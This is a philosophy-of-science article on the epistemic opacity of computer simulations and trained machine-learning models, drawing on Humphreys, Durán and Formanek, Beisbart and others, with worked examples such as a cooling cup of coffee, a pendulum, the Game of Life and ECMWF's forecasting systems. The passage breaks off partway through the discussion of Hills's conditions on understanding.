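# Epistemic transparency of computer simulations and machine learning models, and how it differs from transparency about surveillance

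## Simulations, trained models and two meanings of transparency

A process is epistemically transparent when an observer can know or understand how it produces its results. Philosophers of science discuss epistemic transparency mostly in connection with two kinds of computer program, simulations and trained models. A computer simulation traces, step by step, how a modelled system such as the atmosphere or a galaxy changes over time. A trained model is a program whose numerical parameters come from fitting data rather than from a person writing them. Programs of either kind can give correct answers even when nobody can follow, check or explain how they reached them. This is called epistemic opacity, a term the philosopher Paul Humphreys coined in 2004, according to *Looking Inside Simulation's Black Box*, an article from HLRS, the supercomputing centre in Stuttgart.

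Simulation entered science through meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War. Few people who work with simulations today deny that they are opaque, but philosophers disagree about what transparency would require and whether science needs it. Some ask for knowledge of every relevant step, others for an understanding of why the outcome arose. Still others think that partial transparency is often enough, or that a reliable process is all we need. The word "transparency" is also used in debates about surveillance, where the question is whether people can know that someone is monitoring them.

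The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both a physics-based simulation, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), and a trained model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). Both forecast the same atmosphere, but they were built in quite different ways. ECMWF upgraded both on 12 May 2026.

### Building a simulation

Most simulations in the physical sciences begin with equations from existing theory. For weather, these equations describe how air, heat and moisture move, treating the atmosphere as a continuous fluid. They hold at every point and every instant, and in most cases of interest nobody can solve them with pen and paper. So modellers discretise them by dividing space into cells and time into steps, and replacing each equation with a rule for computing the next values from the present ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer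 Simulations in Science* (2013) defines a computer simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that uses such step-by-step methods to explore the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model. The behaviour is approximate because the program applies the replacement rules and never solves the original equations.

A cup of coffee shows the whole procedure in miniature. Suppose that the coffee cools at a rate proportional to the gap between its temperature T and the temperature of the room:

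dT/dt = −k (T − T_room)

The discretised version computes the temperature one time step Δt later:

T_next = T − k Δt (T − T_room)

For coffee at 80°C in a room at 20°C, with k = 0.1 per minute, the rule with one-minute steps gives 74°C after one minute and 68.6°C after two. This equation is simple enough to solve exactly, and the exact answer after two minutes is 69.1°C, so the simulation is off by about half a degree. Half-minute steps cut the error roughly in half. A single ten-minute step gives room temperature, but the exact answer after ten minutes is 42°C.

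The IFS applies far more elaborate rules of this sort to a grid with points about 9 km apart and 137 vertical levels. Many clouds are smaller than that spacing, so the grid can't represent them individually. Modellers handle them by parametrisation, which means replacing a process too small or too complex to compute with a simple formula. A cloud formula might estimate rain from a cell's average temperature and humidity. The values in such formulas need not follow from physics. Modellers may choose them to limit computation or to improve the forecasts.

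A large simulation is therefore a mixture of parts. Climate models, for example, combine sub-models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and vegetation that different people added at different times. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel describes how kludges accumulate where the sub-models connect. Kludges are small pieces of code that make the model work but have no theoretical basis. Creel takes this point from the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, who studied climate modelling.

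Programmers write the resulting algorithm in a programming language, a compiler translates it for a particular machine, and the machine runs it on a particular set of starting data. A different compiler or computer can yield different numbers, so "a computer simulation" in the narrow sense means one particular implementation, including its language and hardware, rather than the abstract equations.

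In agent-based simulations, which are common in the social sciences, the modeller writes local rules for many individuals and lets them interact, rather than starting from equations supplied by theory. Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation places squares of two colours on a chessboard and gives each a preference about the colour of its neighbours. Even mild preferences led to fully segregated boards. This result surprised people, although anyone can read Schelling's rules in a minute. A simulation's behaviour can therefore be hard to foresee even when its rules are easy to understand.

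### Verification and validation

Practitioners check simulations through verification and validation. In verification, they test whether the program's output is close enough to the true solutions of the model's equations. In validation, they test whether the model represents its target well enough for the purpose at hand. In the coffee example, verification would catch the half-degree error from the one-minute steps, while validation would catch faults in the equation itself, such as leaving out the heat that a real cup without a lid loses by evaporation.

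Verification has two parts. Code verification checks that the code carries out the intended algorithm, and solution verification checks that the algorithm's output approximates the solutions. Scientists can check the output against exact answers, as in the coffee case, but they often use simulation for problems that have no exact answers. They then make the grid finer and the steps shorter and check whether the output converges. Validation relies mainly on comparison with observation, which is difficult because people often simulate what they cannot easily observe. One response is to test parts of the simulation separately against experiments.

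Philosophers have criticised both terms. Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in 1994 that validity belongs to logical arguments, and that calling a model "validated" encourages overconfidence. Winsberg's objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is more fundamental. He argues that the two checks cannot be cleanly separated, because modellers sometimes choose equations that cancel the errors of discretisation.

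If the coffee simulation keeps its one-minute steps but k is changed from 0.1 to 0.0952, it matches the true cooling curve almost perfectly at every minute, because the error in the constant offsets the error from the crude method. Someone who checked only the output would notice neither error, and shortening the steps to improve the simulation would make it less accurate. In a model with thousands of such choices, good agreement with observation does not show which parts are right.

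### Training a neural network

In deep learning, the method behind most current AI systems, developers build a neural network instead of writing the rules for turning an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network as layers of connected processing nodes, or "neurons", which only loosely resemble brain cells. A typical node takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight that represents the strength of the connection, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. The weights and a smaller set of added constants are the network's parameters, and a large network has billions of them.

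Training sets the network's parameters, which start at more or less arbitrary values. The program computes an output for an example whose correct answer the developers know, and measures the error. An algorithm then calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would have reduced the error, and adjusts it accordingly. After enough examples, the network also does well on inputs outside the training data. In a network for images, early layers often come to respond to edges and later ones to faces or objects, although no programmer specified either.

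The ensemble version of AIFS, which produces many forecasts to show the range of possible weather, was trained for 300,000 steps of 16 examples each. These 4.8 million examples, many of them repeats, came from a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2022. The model was then trained for another 7,900 steps on more recent data.

Producing a forecast is a separate operation that takes much less computation than training and leaves the network's weights fixed. The program receives the current state of the atmosphere, computes the state six hours later, and uses that result as the input for the next step, up to 15 days ahead. As Creel notes, a trained model therefore involves two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the learning produces. ECMWF's staff know the learning algorithm completely, since they wrote it, but that doesn't explain how the network gets from today's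 pressure field to next week's storm.

When ECMWF announced that AIFS was operational, it claimed that the model outperformed leading physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. Those are the developer's own figures. However, *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) explains that machine-learned forecast models mostly depend on data from ECMWF's physics-based work, both for training and for the starting point of each forecast. When ECMWF fed data from the new version of the IFS to the old ensemble version of AIFS, the forecasts got worse, so the two systems had to change on the same day.

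Some climate scientists have also built hybrids, using neural networks in place of a simulation's parametrisation formulas for clouds. The philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh, who studied such cases in 2021, doubts that these networks are as reliable as models based on physical principles.

Validation carries over to trained models fairly easily, because researchers can compare forecasts with the weather that followed. Verification carries over only in part. Programmers can check that the training code does what they intended, but the finished network does not have to approximate the solutions of any equation of the atmosphere, so if it forecasts badly, nobody can ask whether the equations or the arithmetic were at fault.

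Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are produced by the same kind of procedure at a much greater scale. During the main stage, called pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adjusts the weights further, for instance by rewarding outputs that human raters prefer. The result is again a very long list of numbers.

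### Black boxes and Burrell's three sources of opacity

People call a system a black box when they can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot see or understand what happens in between. The article from HLRS applies the term to both simulations and machine learning. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider have faced an acute form of this problem. Their detectors register about 600 million particle collisions a second, and algorithms keep around 100 of those and permanently discard the rest, so nobody can check later whether a discarded event was interesting. When some physicists considered using deep neural networks for this selection, others objected that they could no longer reconstruct why the program had discarded an event. Creel quotes one description of the change as "a nightmare".

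In her 2016 article *How the machine 'thinks'*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguishes being unable to see how a system works from being unable to understand it. She traces opacity in machine learning to three sources. The first is secrecy, when a company or government conceals how its system works. The second is a lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code. The third is a mismatch between computation in many dimensions at once and the way people reason.

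Secrecy hardly explains why AIFS is opaque, since its software framework is open source and outsiders can run the model themselves. Lack of skill doesn't explain it either, at least for the specialists who built it. The remaining explanation is the mismatch. If a person checked one multiplication a second without sleeping, a single pass through a network with 100 million weights, which is small by current standards, would take her more than three years. She would then have confirmed that the arithmetic was right, but she would still have no reason for the output that she could give a colleague.

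The philosophical debate is mainly about this mismatch. Creel explicitly sets aside concealment and lack of expertise, and considers only the opacity that troubles skilled and knowledgeable users. This restriction is sensible because the different kinds of opacity need very different remedies. Publication can end secrecy and education can supply skill, but neither does much to help the person with her three years of multiplications.

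Burrell wrote about machine learning, and her scheme fits simulations less well. A meteorologist can explain any one equation in the IFS, but a full run contains far more steps than anyone could go through. HLRS also points to the division of labour in large projects. Each scientist understands one part and relies on colleagues for the others, so no single person understands the whole, even if they are all experts.

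### Other uses of the word "transparent"

Understanding how a process works is different from knowing that one is being observed. The second has no settled name, so "surveillance transparency" here means that monitored people can know that someone is monitoring them, how, and why. Suppose an employer tells an office worker that software logs her keystrokes and uses them to rate her work. She knows that she is being watched and why, but she may have no idea how the program calculates her rating. The engineer who designed the rating formula understands it thoroughly, but he may not know that a copy is running on his own laptop.

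Software engineers use "transparent" differently, to describe a component that its users need not notice. A network file system is transparent in this sense if people open a file on a distant machine exactly as they would open one on their own. Turilli and Floridi (2009), in *The ethics of information transparency*, contrast this usage with the one in business and information ethics, where transparency means making information visible by disclosing it, and they judge the two meanings irreconcilable. The engineers' usage can mislead badly, because a monitoring program that runs "transparently" in their sense is one that the user never notices.

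## The view that transparency means knowing every relevant step

A few writers had noticed before 2004 that simulations are hard to see into, but philosophers of science took up the question because of Humphreys's book *Extending Ourselves*, published that year. He thought of a simulation as a long series of steps from a starting state to a final state, and he called it opaque when people cannot examine those steps. Beisbart's *Opacity thought through* (2021) quotes the central passage, where Humphreys writes that "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification". According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, opacity arises when a computation is too fast for people to follow in detail, or when no explicit algorithm links its inputs to its outputs.

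Creel reports that Humphreys also held that a model is transparent if people can break it down into modular steps, each "methodologically acceptable" both alone and in combination with the others. The coffee simulation meets this condition because anyone who accepts the cooling rule can explain what she did at each step and why the rule allowed it.

### The definitions of 2009

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". He calls it essentially epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X ever to know them all.

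Since opacity is relative to an agent, the same program can be opaque to one person and transparent to another. But Humphreys often calls simulations opaque without saying to whom. Beisbart suggests reading this as opacity to a human being, or a scientist, of average abilities. The exact level of ability matters little, because nobody comes close to knowing every relevant step of a large simulation.

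The time matters because people learn. On Monday, the coffee program is opaque to a student who knows only that it prints temperatures. By Friday she has learned the rule, and the program is transparent to her, although its code has not changed.

The word "all" makes the standard very strict. Under the definition, a process is opaque to someone who knows 999 of its 1,000 relevant steps, just as it is to someone who knows none. Humphreys recognized that partial opacity could also be defined, but left that to the reader. "All" also means that the standard applies to the steps taken together. A person may be able to check any step she picks but not every step, much as she could read any book in a national library but not the whole library.

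Humphreys illustrates "relevant" with a mathematical proof, in which one reader needs a step that another finds too trivial to write down. He adds in a footnote that what counts as relevant depends on the kind of process, but doesn't elaborate.

The definition of essential opacity refers to the agent's nature instead of a particular time, which raises the question of what kind of impossibility Humphreys meant. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) rule out logical impossibility because there is no contradiction in supposing that a person checks a billion billion steps. Metaphysical impossibility would require an agreed account of human nature, which philosophers have disputed since Aristotle, and physical impossibility would depend on which physical theory one adopts. Durán and Formanek therefore settle for a common-sense reading, on which a task is impossible for people if they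 cannot do it with finite time, space and mental capacities.

That reading fits Humphreys well, because he insists that philosophers of science should look at what is possible in practice. He points out that a weather model would be useless for prediction if a run took a million years, and he calls the idea of a future computer that calculates everything instantly "a philosophical fantasy".

A rough calculation supports him. The fastest supercomputers carry out about 10^18 operations a second. Suppose that a person checks a single second of such a machine's work, at one operation a second and without ever resting. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so she needs

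10^18 ÷ (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 3.2 × 10^10 years

This is about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. If all eight billion people alive shared the work, they would still need about four years for that one second of computing, and about 14,000 years for an hour of it. Nobody would know all the steps, since each person would have seen only her own share. Humphreys grants that large research teams also divide up work that no member understands as a whole, but he thinks that opacity in computational science has very different sources. In a team, some colleague usually understands each part of the work, but nobody understands most of the individual operations in a simulation.

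In 2004 Humphreys concluded that "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency for computational science" (quoted in Creel). He recommended that scientists improve their models by trial and error and treat what lies between the equations and their solutions as a black box. By 2009 he was arguing more broadly that many sciences now have "superior, non-human, epistemic authorities", whereas philosophers from Locke and Hume to Quine and Kuhn had assumed that humans produce scientific knowledge and are the final judges of it. He argued that people must somehow evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities, and he called this the anthropocentric predicament.

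The calculation shows that nobody can know every step of a large simulation. This is a reason for scientists to stop insisting on transparency only if no weaker kind is worth having. Creel, who distinguishes three kinds of transparency, thinks that giving up on it is premature.

### The four-colour theorem and surveyability

Mathematicians met a similar problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. If some map needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map. Appel and Haken showed that this map would contain at least one of more than 1,000 arrangements of countries. They also showed that each arrangement is "reducible", meaning that it cannot occur in a smallest counterexample. So there is no counterexample. They used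 a computer to establish reducibility, because no person could have done so in a reasonable time.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko responded in 1979 with the notion of surveyability. A proof is surveyable if it "can be definitively checked by members of the mathematical community" (quoted in Beisbart), by which Tymoczko meant checked by hand. He concluded that Appel and Haken's proof is not surveyable. Paul Teller objected a year later that Appel and Haken did survey every configuration, though with a computer's help.

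Teller's objection applies to simulations too. If a survey by machine counts, scientists could make a simulation transparent by writing a second program to check every operation. But they could not go through the second program's operations by hand either, so they would have to trust that program instead. They might have good reasons to trust it, for instance if it is much simpler, but those reasons would not come from having examined the steps.

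Durán and Formanek borrowed Tymoczko's idea to make Humphreys's definition more exact. They argue that a process with what Humphreys calls "epistemically relevant elements" is more than a chain of causes, and that we can understand it as a justification, meaning an argument from premises to a conclusion. The relevant elements are then the steps of the argument. They also replaced "knowing" a step with having access to it and being able to survey it, so that a process is opaque to an agent who "doesn't have access to and can't survey all of the steps of the justification".

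Durán and Formanek mention access separately because a program may discard its intermediate values before anybody can look at them. Even if the program stored every value, the agent would probably still be unable to check them all. The wording of the definition doesn't quite match this reasoning. Because it uses "and", a process is opaque to an agent only if she lacks both access and the ability to survey it. Someone who has a complete record that she could never finish checking has access, so the process would not be opaque to her. They plainly don't intend this, so they need "or" instead of "and".

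Their account of surveyability also needs some repair. They call a justification surveyable if it is finite in length and checkable in finite time, but a justification with 10^18 steps that takes 32 billion years to check meets both conditions. They add that how large these finite limits can be depends on the agent. This qualification is essential, because without it every program that eventually stops would be surveyable. A surveyable justification has to be short enough for the particular agent to check in the time she has.

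What an agent already knows also affects how many steps she has to check. A programmer who understands her machine's circuits can justify every step of a program that prints "hello world". She may treat a component she already understands, such as the circuit that adds two binary digits, as a single step. The program is therefore not opaque to her, although running it involves an enormous number of physical events.

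### Which steps are relevant?

Beisbart thinks Humphreys's definition is unclear in two places. One is the word "know". Knowing a step might mean knowing that it exists, what it is for, what its inputs and outputs were, or whether its result is correct. A meteorologist could know what a certain multiplication in the IFS is for without knowing its result in a particular forecast.

Beisbart also sees a dilemma in the phrase "relevant elements". A scientist can divide the same run into steps in many ways. Suppose she divides a ten-day forecast into ten coarse steps, one for each day. All ten seem relevant, but she can easily know their results because she reads them in the output, so the simulation is not opaque to her. If she instead divides it into single additions and multiplications, she cannot know all of them, but it is doubtful that each is relevant. If they are not, the simulation is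 again not opaque. Humphreys himself gives some grounds for this doubt. He wrote in 2004 that leaving out detail can improve understanding, and in 2009 he recalled the old question of whether the users of a scientific instrument need to know how it works inside.

A defender of Humphreys could reply that any multiplication in a weather simulation might matter, since small errors can grow until they change the forecast for the tenth day. This is true, but it shows only that a step can affect the result, not that someone must know the step to be justified in believing the result. Forecasters run many forecasts from slightly different starting values and rely on what most of them have in common, which doesn't require knowing the result of any single multiplication.

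Defining relevance by each agent's interests doesn't help either. Beisbart points out that a simulation would then be transparent to anyone who didn't care about its steps.

Beisbart acknowledges that how one divides up the run no longer matters if Durán and Formanek take knowing a step to mean having checked its correctness by hand. The simulation is then opaque whether it is divided into ten coarse steps, each too long for anyone to check by hand, or 10^18 fine steps, which are too many for anyone to check. Beisbart objects that this merely restates the familiar problem of verification, since practitioners have long known that they cannot verify a simulation by hand and have developed tests for that reason. He also thinks that people can lack more than this kind of knowledge, and his own account requires them to understand why an outcome arose.

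His complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that the definition is false. Durán and Formanek identify a real limit that practitioners already knew about. They also narrow the subject, because their kind of opacity concerns only whether the program computed what its model implies. Someone could overcome this opacity completely and still not know whether the model resembles the atmosphere.

### Speed, size and degrees of opacity

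Humphreys wrote in 2004 that opaque models are "too fast for humans to follow in detail". He thought a computation would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a human to examine each step. Creel replies that a program's size and complexity, not its speed, make it impossible to check. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer happens too fast to follow, but a person can understand it afterwards by reading the code and the records of the run. Slowing down a large computation would not help, because at one operation a second, the run in the earlier example would last 32 billion years.

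The two diagnoses call for different remedies. If speed were the obstacle, scientists could overcome it by storing a complete record of the run. If size is the obstacle, they need a smaller program or a way of understanding it without going through every step. In 2009, Humphreys described most simulations as "so fast and so complex" that nobody can in practice reproduce or understand them, so he could drop the point about speed without changing his view much. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton included size in his definition. He calls a model simulatable if a human can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time.

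Creel doesn't think this is enough either, because someone who works through one prediction learns about only one path through the program. Some paths are very easy to follow, such as one that stops at once with an error message, and nobody would call a whole climate model transparent because of it. Since Humphreys's 2009 definitions apply to processes, he could reply that he meant only individual runs. But scientists usually want to know how a program will behave on inputs they haven't tried yet, and they can't learn that just by knowing every step of one run.

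If size is the obstacle, it seems natural to treat opacity as a matter of degree. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* argues that Humphreys's definitions allow for this, although most of the literature treats opacity as a yes-or-no property. An agent can learn more about a process over time, two agents can know different amounts about it, and the same agent can find one process harder to understand than another. In San Pedro's view, people may reduce the opacity of a simulation, but some processes are essentially opaque, which means that people's own nature prevents them from reducing the opacity below a certain threshold.

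He illustrates this with a pendulum. If θ is the angle of the pendulum from the vertical, L its length and g the acceleration due to gravity, its motion obeys

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0

San Pedro treats this equation as one that requires numerical methods, and hence a simulation. For small swings, however, sin θ is almost equal to θ. An expert who makes that replacement gets an equation that she can solve on paper:

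θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t)

Here θ₀ is the angle at which she releases the pendulum. San Pedro regards this solution as fully transparent and concludes that scientists can sometimes remove opacity altogether by using what they know.

When the pendulum swings 10 degrees to either side, the simple formula gives the time of a full swing to within about a fifth of one per cent, but at 90 degrees the true time is about 18 per cent longer than the formula predicts. So the expert has made an easier problem transparent and left the original as opaque as before. San Pedro considers a related objection, that the expert is no longer running a computer simulation, and answers that simulation in a broad sense includes choosing and simplifying the model. He also raises the worry that expertise may itself be opaque, in which case it would only move the opacity elsewhere.

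His example also casts doubt on the idea that a process is transparent when its equations have an exact solution. The full pendulum equation has an exact solution in terms of elliptic functions, but people still need a numerical procedure to get a number out of it. The same is true of the cosine, and San Pedro says that the two cases differ only in how many steps, and how much computer time or effort, they take. The number of steps that someone must check is therefore a better guide to opacity than whether a problem has an exact solution.

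### Software practice and the agent's limits

Julian Newman doubts that the opacity of simulations is essential. As Durán and Formanek report his view, it is a symptom of modellers' failure to adopt sound software engineering methods. He holds that "well architected software is not epistemically opaque", because its modular structure helps people avoid errors, find the ones they make, and add new parts later. This seems right about kludges. A team that keeps its ocean and atmosphere models separate, and clearly documents what each passes to the other, will find a mistake sooner than a team that has patched the two together for twenty years.

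Durán and Formanek answer that good software practice also creates opacity. Programmers deliberately hide details that matter at a lower level but would distract them at a higher one, such as how the machine physically carries out a command. This is usually good, but it means a programmer who follows the best advice will not know every step.

Newman's remedy works much better for the text of a program than for a run of it. If a climate model has a million lines of code and a scientist needs a minute to check each line, she would finish in about eight years of full-time work, and a team of ten could finish in less than one. That is expensive but possible, and good structure would make it much easier. A run of the same program may involve 10^18 operations or more, and tidier code does little to reduce that number. So Newman is right that much of the opacity modellers complain about is avoidable,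 but Humphreys is right that nobody could check a full run.

In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) thinks that Humphreys and his successors are wrong to explain opacity by something the agent lacks, such as skill, good practice or a different nature. He argues that some cases of opacity in simulations and machine learning do not arise from the agent's limits and would not go away if the agent improved. He calls these cases agent-neutral and agent-independent.

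A program could take random numbers from a physical source, overwrite each intermediate value, and keep no record. Once the run had finished, even a being with unlimited patience and memory could not work out which steps led to the result. It would be odd to blame this on the nature of human beings. Humphreys's basic definition still classifies the case correctly, since the run is opaque to every later agent. Alvarado's criticism therefore applies mainly to Humphreys's explanation of opacity, and only slightly to his definition. The distinction matters in practice because the remedy here is to change the program so that it keeps a record, and no amount of training would let users recover the steps.

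### Is any of this new?

Humphreys wrote his 2009 article in reply to the philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who denied that simulations raise new philosophical problems. Durán (2018) reports in *Computer simulations in science and engineering* that they accepted simulation as an important novelty in science but argued that a new scientific method need not bring new philosophy. In their view, the philosophical problems that come up are mostly variants of old ones, and the problems specific to simulations are "mostly of a mathematical or psychological, not philosophical nature".

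Frigg and Reiss divide the questions about a simulation into two groups. Some are about whether the model represents its target well enough, given what it simplifies and leaves out, and these arise for scientific models with or without a computer. The others are about whether the program comes close enough to solving the model's equations, and they belong to mathematics. Frigg and Reiss compare an ordinary pendulum with a double pendulum, which has a second pendulum hanging from the end of the first. The double pendulum's equations have to be solved numerically, but their symbols still stand for angles, lengths and masses, so they relate to the world in the same way as the ordinary pendulum's equations.

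Humphreys accepts that the symbols keep their meaning, but replies that scientists must also connect the model to data, and that for the double pendulum they do this through a process whose details they cannot follow. He also rejects the claim that a mathematical problem cannot be a philosophical one, citing Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the four-colour proof as counterexamples. Chemists, he adds, can calculate energy levels directly from quantum mechanics only for the smallest molecules. For the rest they use approximations, which they choose according to what their computers can handle, so their decisions about the model and about the computation depend on each other.

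Winsberg's reply to Frigg and Reiss relies on the same point. Their division works only if scientists can carry out verification and validation separately, and he argues that they often cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his warning that, unlike the results of simple computations, "the results of simulations are not automatically reliable". Modellers use techniques that neither mathematics nor the theory of the target justifies, and they judge those techniques partly by whether the finished simulation behaves well. The coffee simulation with its altered constant was a small example.

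The Arakawa operator is a well-known example from meteorology. In 1956 Norman Phillips published a simulation of the circulation of the whole atmosphere. It produced realistic winds at first, but after about a month of simulated time the flow broke up into noise, and shorter time steps did not fix the problem. In 1966 Akio Arakawa published a solution, a new way to discretise the part of the equations that describes how the wind carries rotating air along. His operator keeps the total kinetic energy of the simulated flow constant in that part of the calculation, which prevents the errors from growing without limit. Real air, however, loses kinetic energy to friction. Someone on Winsberg's side of the debate can therefore argue that modellers adopted the operator because it kept the simulation stable, not because the theory of the atmosphere called for it.

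Frigg and Reiss can reasonably reply that Arakawa's operator replaces a term for frictionless flow, and that this term also conserves energy in the original, continuous equations. Arakawa therefore arguably preserved a feature of the mathematics that earlier methods had damaged, which would make his work a contribution to verification in the ordinary sense. The cloud formulas in weather models are better evidence for Winsberg, because modellers may set the numbers in them by looking at the forecasts, and this adjustment can compensate for faults in both the physics and the discretisation.

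Others doubt the novelty because, as a post on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) points out, people are often opaque to one another in Humphreys's sense, and even to themselves, since they have no access to many of the processes in their own brains. But Humphreys made a narrower claim, that before the 1940s scientists had no way to automate the path from a theory to its applications so that parts of it became completely inaccessible to them. An astronomer in 1900 didn't know what her neurons were doing when she predicted an eclipse, but she could write down her calculation for a colleague to go through line by line.

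Durán takes a middle position, on which simulations are philosophically novel if they give old philosophical problems a new meaning. That seems to have happened to the question of whether people must be able to check a justification for themselves. The Arakawa operator also shows how little such checking might achieve. A meteorologist who had gone through every step of an improved version of Phillips's simulation would know that the program had applied the operator each time and done the arithmetic correctly, but she might still have no idea why the simulated winds no longer turned into noise.

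## The view that transparency means understanding why an outcome arose

Humphreys thought that no human could know every step of a large simulation, but Beisbart imagines a scientist, Susan, who knows all the relevant details of every computation in a run and has checked that each one is correct. He argues that the run would still not be fully transparent to her, because she may lack two further things.

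Susan may not grasp how the steps are connected. For example, a variable may have risen above 1 because it had been above 0.8 one step earlier, while two other variables were each above 0.1. Susan has all of these values in her records, but she may not recognise them as the reason. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if, say, one computation had gone wrong in a particular way, because her records cover only what did happen.

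The first gap is narrower than Beisbart suggests, since nobody can check a step without knowing which values went into it. But Susan could know where every value came from and still not know which of a million earlier values could have been different without affecting the final result. That is a question about altered cases, so his argument depends mostly on the second gap.

### Conway's Game of Life

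Anyone with squared paper can put themselves in Susan's position by playing the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised around 1970. Each square, or cell, of an endless grid is either live or dead and has eight neighbours. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. All other cells are dead at the next step.

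A row of four live cells becomes a stable ring of six within two steps. A row of five spreads out into four separate rows of three after six steps, and these flip between horizontal and vertical forever. A row of six also spreads out, but every cell is dead by the twelfth step. A reader who works through all three runs by hand will know every step of them, but will probably still not know what a row of seven does. One arrangement of only five live cells keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down.

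Beisbart uses the Game of Life against a definition that Alvarado and Humphreys proposed in 2017. They call a representation opaque if people cannot scrutinise and understand the states it describes or the rules that lead from one state to the next. The game's states and rules are extremely simple, but people still find it very hard to understand how its outcomes arise.

One could reply that there is nothing more to understand. *Explaining with Simulations* (Jebeile 2018) discusses processes that the physicist Stephen Wolfram called computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can work out their outcome without going through the steps. If the row of six is such a case, the list of its twelve steps is the whole explanation, and Susan understands the outcome as well as anyone could.

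For some patterns, however, players have found shortcuts. One such pattern is the glider, a shape of five cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. Someone who recognises a glider in an empty part of the grid knows that it will be 100 cells further along the diagonal after 400 steps, and she can say where it would have ended up if it had started elsewhere. This knowledge isn't in Susan's records, although it follows from the same rules.

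### Opacity as difficulty

Beisbart starts from the ordinary meaning of "opaque", which is hard to see through or hard to understand. He proposes that a run of a simulation is opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its outcome arose. These scientists have built the program, know its model and implementation, and have just run it for the first time. He considers a method opaque to the extent that its typical applications are.

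Beisbart defines opacity by difficulty because the alternatives seem wrong to him. If opacity were merely a lack of knowledge, a program would be opaque to someone who hadn't bothered to look at it. If it meant that knowledge was impossible, nobody could overcome it. Because difficulty comes in degrees, so does opacity on his account, as it does on San Pedro's. For Beisbart, how much difficulty makes a method opaque without qualification depends on the context.

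A simulation run can be transparent under Humphreys's definition but opaque under this proposal, or the reverse. The row of six is transparent under Humphreys's definition to anyone who has worked through it, but Beisbart would still ask whether she understands why the cells died out. Suppose instead that someone simulates two minutes of cooling coffee in steps of a billionth of a second. The program takes 120 billion steps, and checking them at one a second would take a person about 3,800 years. Under Humphreys's definition, the run is opaque if those steps are relevant. But she can understand from the exact solution why the coffee ends up at 69.1°C, so the run is hardly opaque in Beisbart's sense. He explicitly allows for this, because he doesn't think every run of an opaque method has to be opaque.

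### The HadCM3 sea-level projection

Beisbart's main example is HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office whose atmosphere and ocean components exchange data once per simulated day. In 2000, the climate scientists Jonathan Gregory and Jason Lowe reported that in HadCM3 the global average sea level rises by 0.44 m from 1990 to 2100.

Beisbart distinguishes between a simulation's output, outcome and result. In a simulation of sea-level rise, the output is the number 0.44, perhaps with a unit. The outcome is that the sea level in the model rises by 0.44 m. The result is what scientists conclude about the real ocean. His account concerns only the outcome, so even a simulation of an imaginary world can be opaque.

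He distinguishes three ways to explain why the outcome arose:

- The physical explanation starts from the initial state of the hardware and uses the laws that govern circuits to derive its final state.
- The computational explanation starts from the initial numbers and follows the algorithm to the final ones.
- The representational explanation stays within the model. The ocean and atmosphere began in a certain state and changed according to certain laws, and so the sea rose by 0.44 m.

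The first two also need a translation from a pattern of voltages or a list of numbers into a statement about sea level. The last two depend on the levels below working properly. An algorithm doesn't explain the outcome if the hardware has failed, and neither do the model's laws if the program solves them badly.

Beisbart thinks that nobody can know the physical or the computational explanation, because both contain far too much detail, but that a scientist can know the representational one. She can look up the initial state and the model's laws, and verification can give her good grounds to believe that the program solves the equations closely enough. To learn that these premises lead to a rise of 0.44 m, she only has to look at the program's output. So he concludes that knowing why the outcome arose is not especially difficult.

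She learns very little this way, because if the program had given 0.32 m, she would have offered the same explanation with only the number changed. Beisbart therefore also requires understanding, and he takes his account of it from the philosopher Alison Hills.

### Hills's conditions on understanding

Hills lists six abilities that a person must have to understand why something is so. The person must be able to follow someone else's explanation, give it in her own words, draw the right conclusion from it, and supply it when she knows only the conclusion. She must also be able to do the last two things in similar cases, inferring how the outcome would change if the circumstances changed and which circumstances would have led to a different outcome.

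The coffee example meets the conditions on altered cases easily. Its exact solution is

T(t) = T_room + (T₀ − T_room) e^(−kt)

where T₀ is the starting temperature. Suppose that the coffee had started at 90°C instead of 80°C. After two minutes it would have been at 20 + 70 e^(−0.2) ≈ 77.3°C. Working backwards is just as easy. For the coffee to reach 65°C in that time instead of 69.1°C, k would have to be ½ ln(60/45) ≈ 0.144 instead of 0.1.

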